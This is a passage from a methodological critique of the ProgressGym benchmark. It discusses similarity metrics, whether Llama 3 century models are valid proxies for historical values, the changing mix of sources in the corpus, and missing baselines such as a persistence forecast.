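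ProgressGym has too little data to estimate a covariance matrix. A matrix for 19 dimensions has 190 separate entries, which data from nine centuries can't determine, and a matrix estimated from nine vectors has no inverse. Averaging within each of the four groups of dimensions and then weighting the groups equally would be cruder, but it wouldn't require estimating anything.

The best argument for cosine is that it removes differences of scale between models. Two models may hold the same values with different degrees of confidence, and a benchmark probably shouldn't penalize a system for hedging. That is a good reason to ignore scale, but ordinary cosine ignores scaling toward zero, while a hesitant model's answers move toward one half. Suppose a century's values are (0.8, 0.5, 0.2), and an AI system holds the same views at half the strength, answering (0.65, 0.5, 0.35). Their ordinary cosine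 is 0.977, lower than the cosine of no change in the invented example. Subtracting one half from every value before computing the cosine makes it exactly 1. Cosine also doesn't remove the effect of a system's tendency to agree with everything, which adds the same amount to each of its answers.

Whether scale should count depends on the purpose. Centered cosine is reasonable for checking that an AI system has roughly the same priorities as the people it serves. Euclidean distance relative to persistence is better for scoring a prediction of how many people will accept same-sex relations in 2040, because that prediction has to get the scale right.

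### Models in place of people

Every score in ProgressGym also depends on how well the century models represent the people of their century, because both the forecast and the outcome come from versions of Llama 3. In a survey-based test, the observed positions come from people, though they contain sampling error.

In the final version of the paper, Qiu and colleagues concede that the models seem to have "limited ability" to "reflect historical value trends". On the worldview dimensions, the similarity between two century models generally falls as the centuries get further apart, as one would hope. On the dimensions for harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, it stays high across all nine centuries. Qiu and colleagues suggest that these basic parts of morality have been relatively stable. But the same pattern would appear if a few rounds of extra training had barely changed the values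 Llama 3 learned from modern text, and the similarities can't show which explanation is right. The researchers later trained a second set of models, hoping to capture historical values better.

Other evidence makes the second explanation plausible. ProgressGym includes a reply from the 70-billion-parameter 13th-century model to a question about God and the king. The statement that "in many monarchies" people consider the king to be appointed by God sounds like a modern encyclopedia, not like someone who lived under such a king. The researchers also cleaned the training text with Mistral 7B, a 2023 language model, which they instructed to translate older English into modern English.

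The mix of sources also changes over time. All text before 1473 comes from Project Gutenberg, an online library of public-domain books, which supplied only about 3,100 documents for the entire period. Legal texts make up roughly two-thirds of the collection but begin in 1710, so a shift in measured values between the 17th and 18th centuries could reflect a shift from books to law. More than 99% of the documents are in English. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge both the narrow range of cultures and the possible bias from the changing mix.

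Developers have since trained models from scratch on text from before a cutoff date, rather than starting from a modern model. One is Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text published before 1930. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), Talkie's developers used only conventional software to read scanned pages, because newer AI tools can insert modern facts into old text. Models like this would be better proxies, at least for the centuries that left enough text to train on. But Yakura and colleagues warn that talking to one does not establish what people of its time believed. Those who wrote books and newspapers were a small and unusual part of the population.

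Researchers could check the proxies in the one period for which surveys exist. They could train a separate model on text from each decade since the 1970s, ask each one the GSS questions, and compare its answers with the published shares of respondents giving each answer. If the models' answers did not reflect the rise in acceptance of same-sex relations, there would be little reason to trust such models as proxies for moral views in the 14th century.

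### The missing persistence forecast

The lifelong methods are an imperfect stand-in for a persistence forecast because they combine two sources of error. The AI system may fail to learn the current century's values, and those values may then change. A true persistence forecast would skip the AI system and score the current century model's own vector against the vectors of later centuries. This would need no training, and the researchers already have all the vectors.

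Suppose that Predict has 36 terms and that the persistence forecast scored 35. Foresight could then add at most one point. Lifelong DPO falls more than four points short of the maximum, and most of that gap would come from failing to learn current values, so a developer would gain more from better training than from any forecast. If the persistence forecast scored 25 instead, lifelong DPO's 31.7 would be hard to explain, because a system trained only on current values would be closer to future values than the current values themselves are. The most likely cause would be that the system had kept modern values from its original training. Readers would learn more about the methods from either result than from the present table.

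An answerer who is indifferent on every question would be a useful second baseline, because a flat 50% does so well on the GSS data. For Coevolve, the natural baseline is a run in which the simulated population never hears from the AI system. A method could score well on Coevolve by having almost no influence, so without that run we can't tell whether second-order extrapolation helped the population progress or only interfered less than the lifelong method.

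PKU-Alignment, the Peking University group that maintains the benchmark, names predictive "as opposed to explanatory" power as a key challenge in its *ProgressGym* slides. The group also set up a public leaderboard for new methods. According to the documentation page *Judge*, the leaderboard calculates its own ranking score from each method's results to prevent manipulation. An archived copy of the leaderboard page, *ProgressGym-LeaderBoard*, shows a runtime error and no scores, so the rankings in the 2024 paper remain the ones to judge the methods by.
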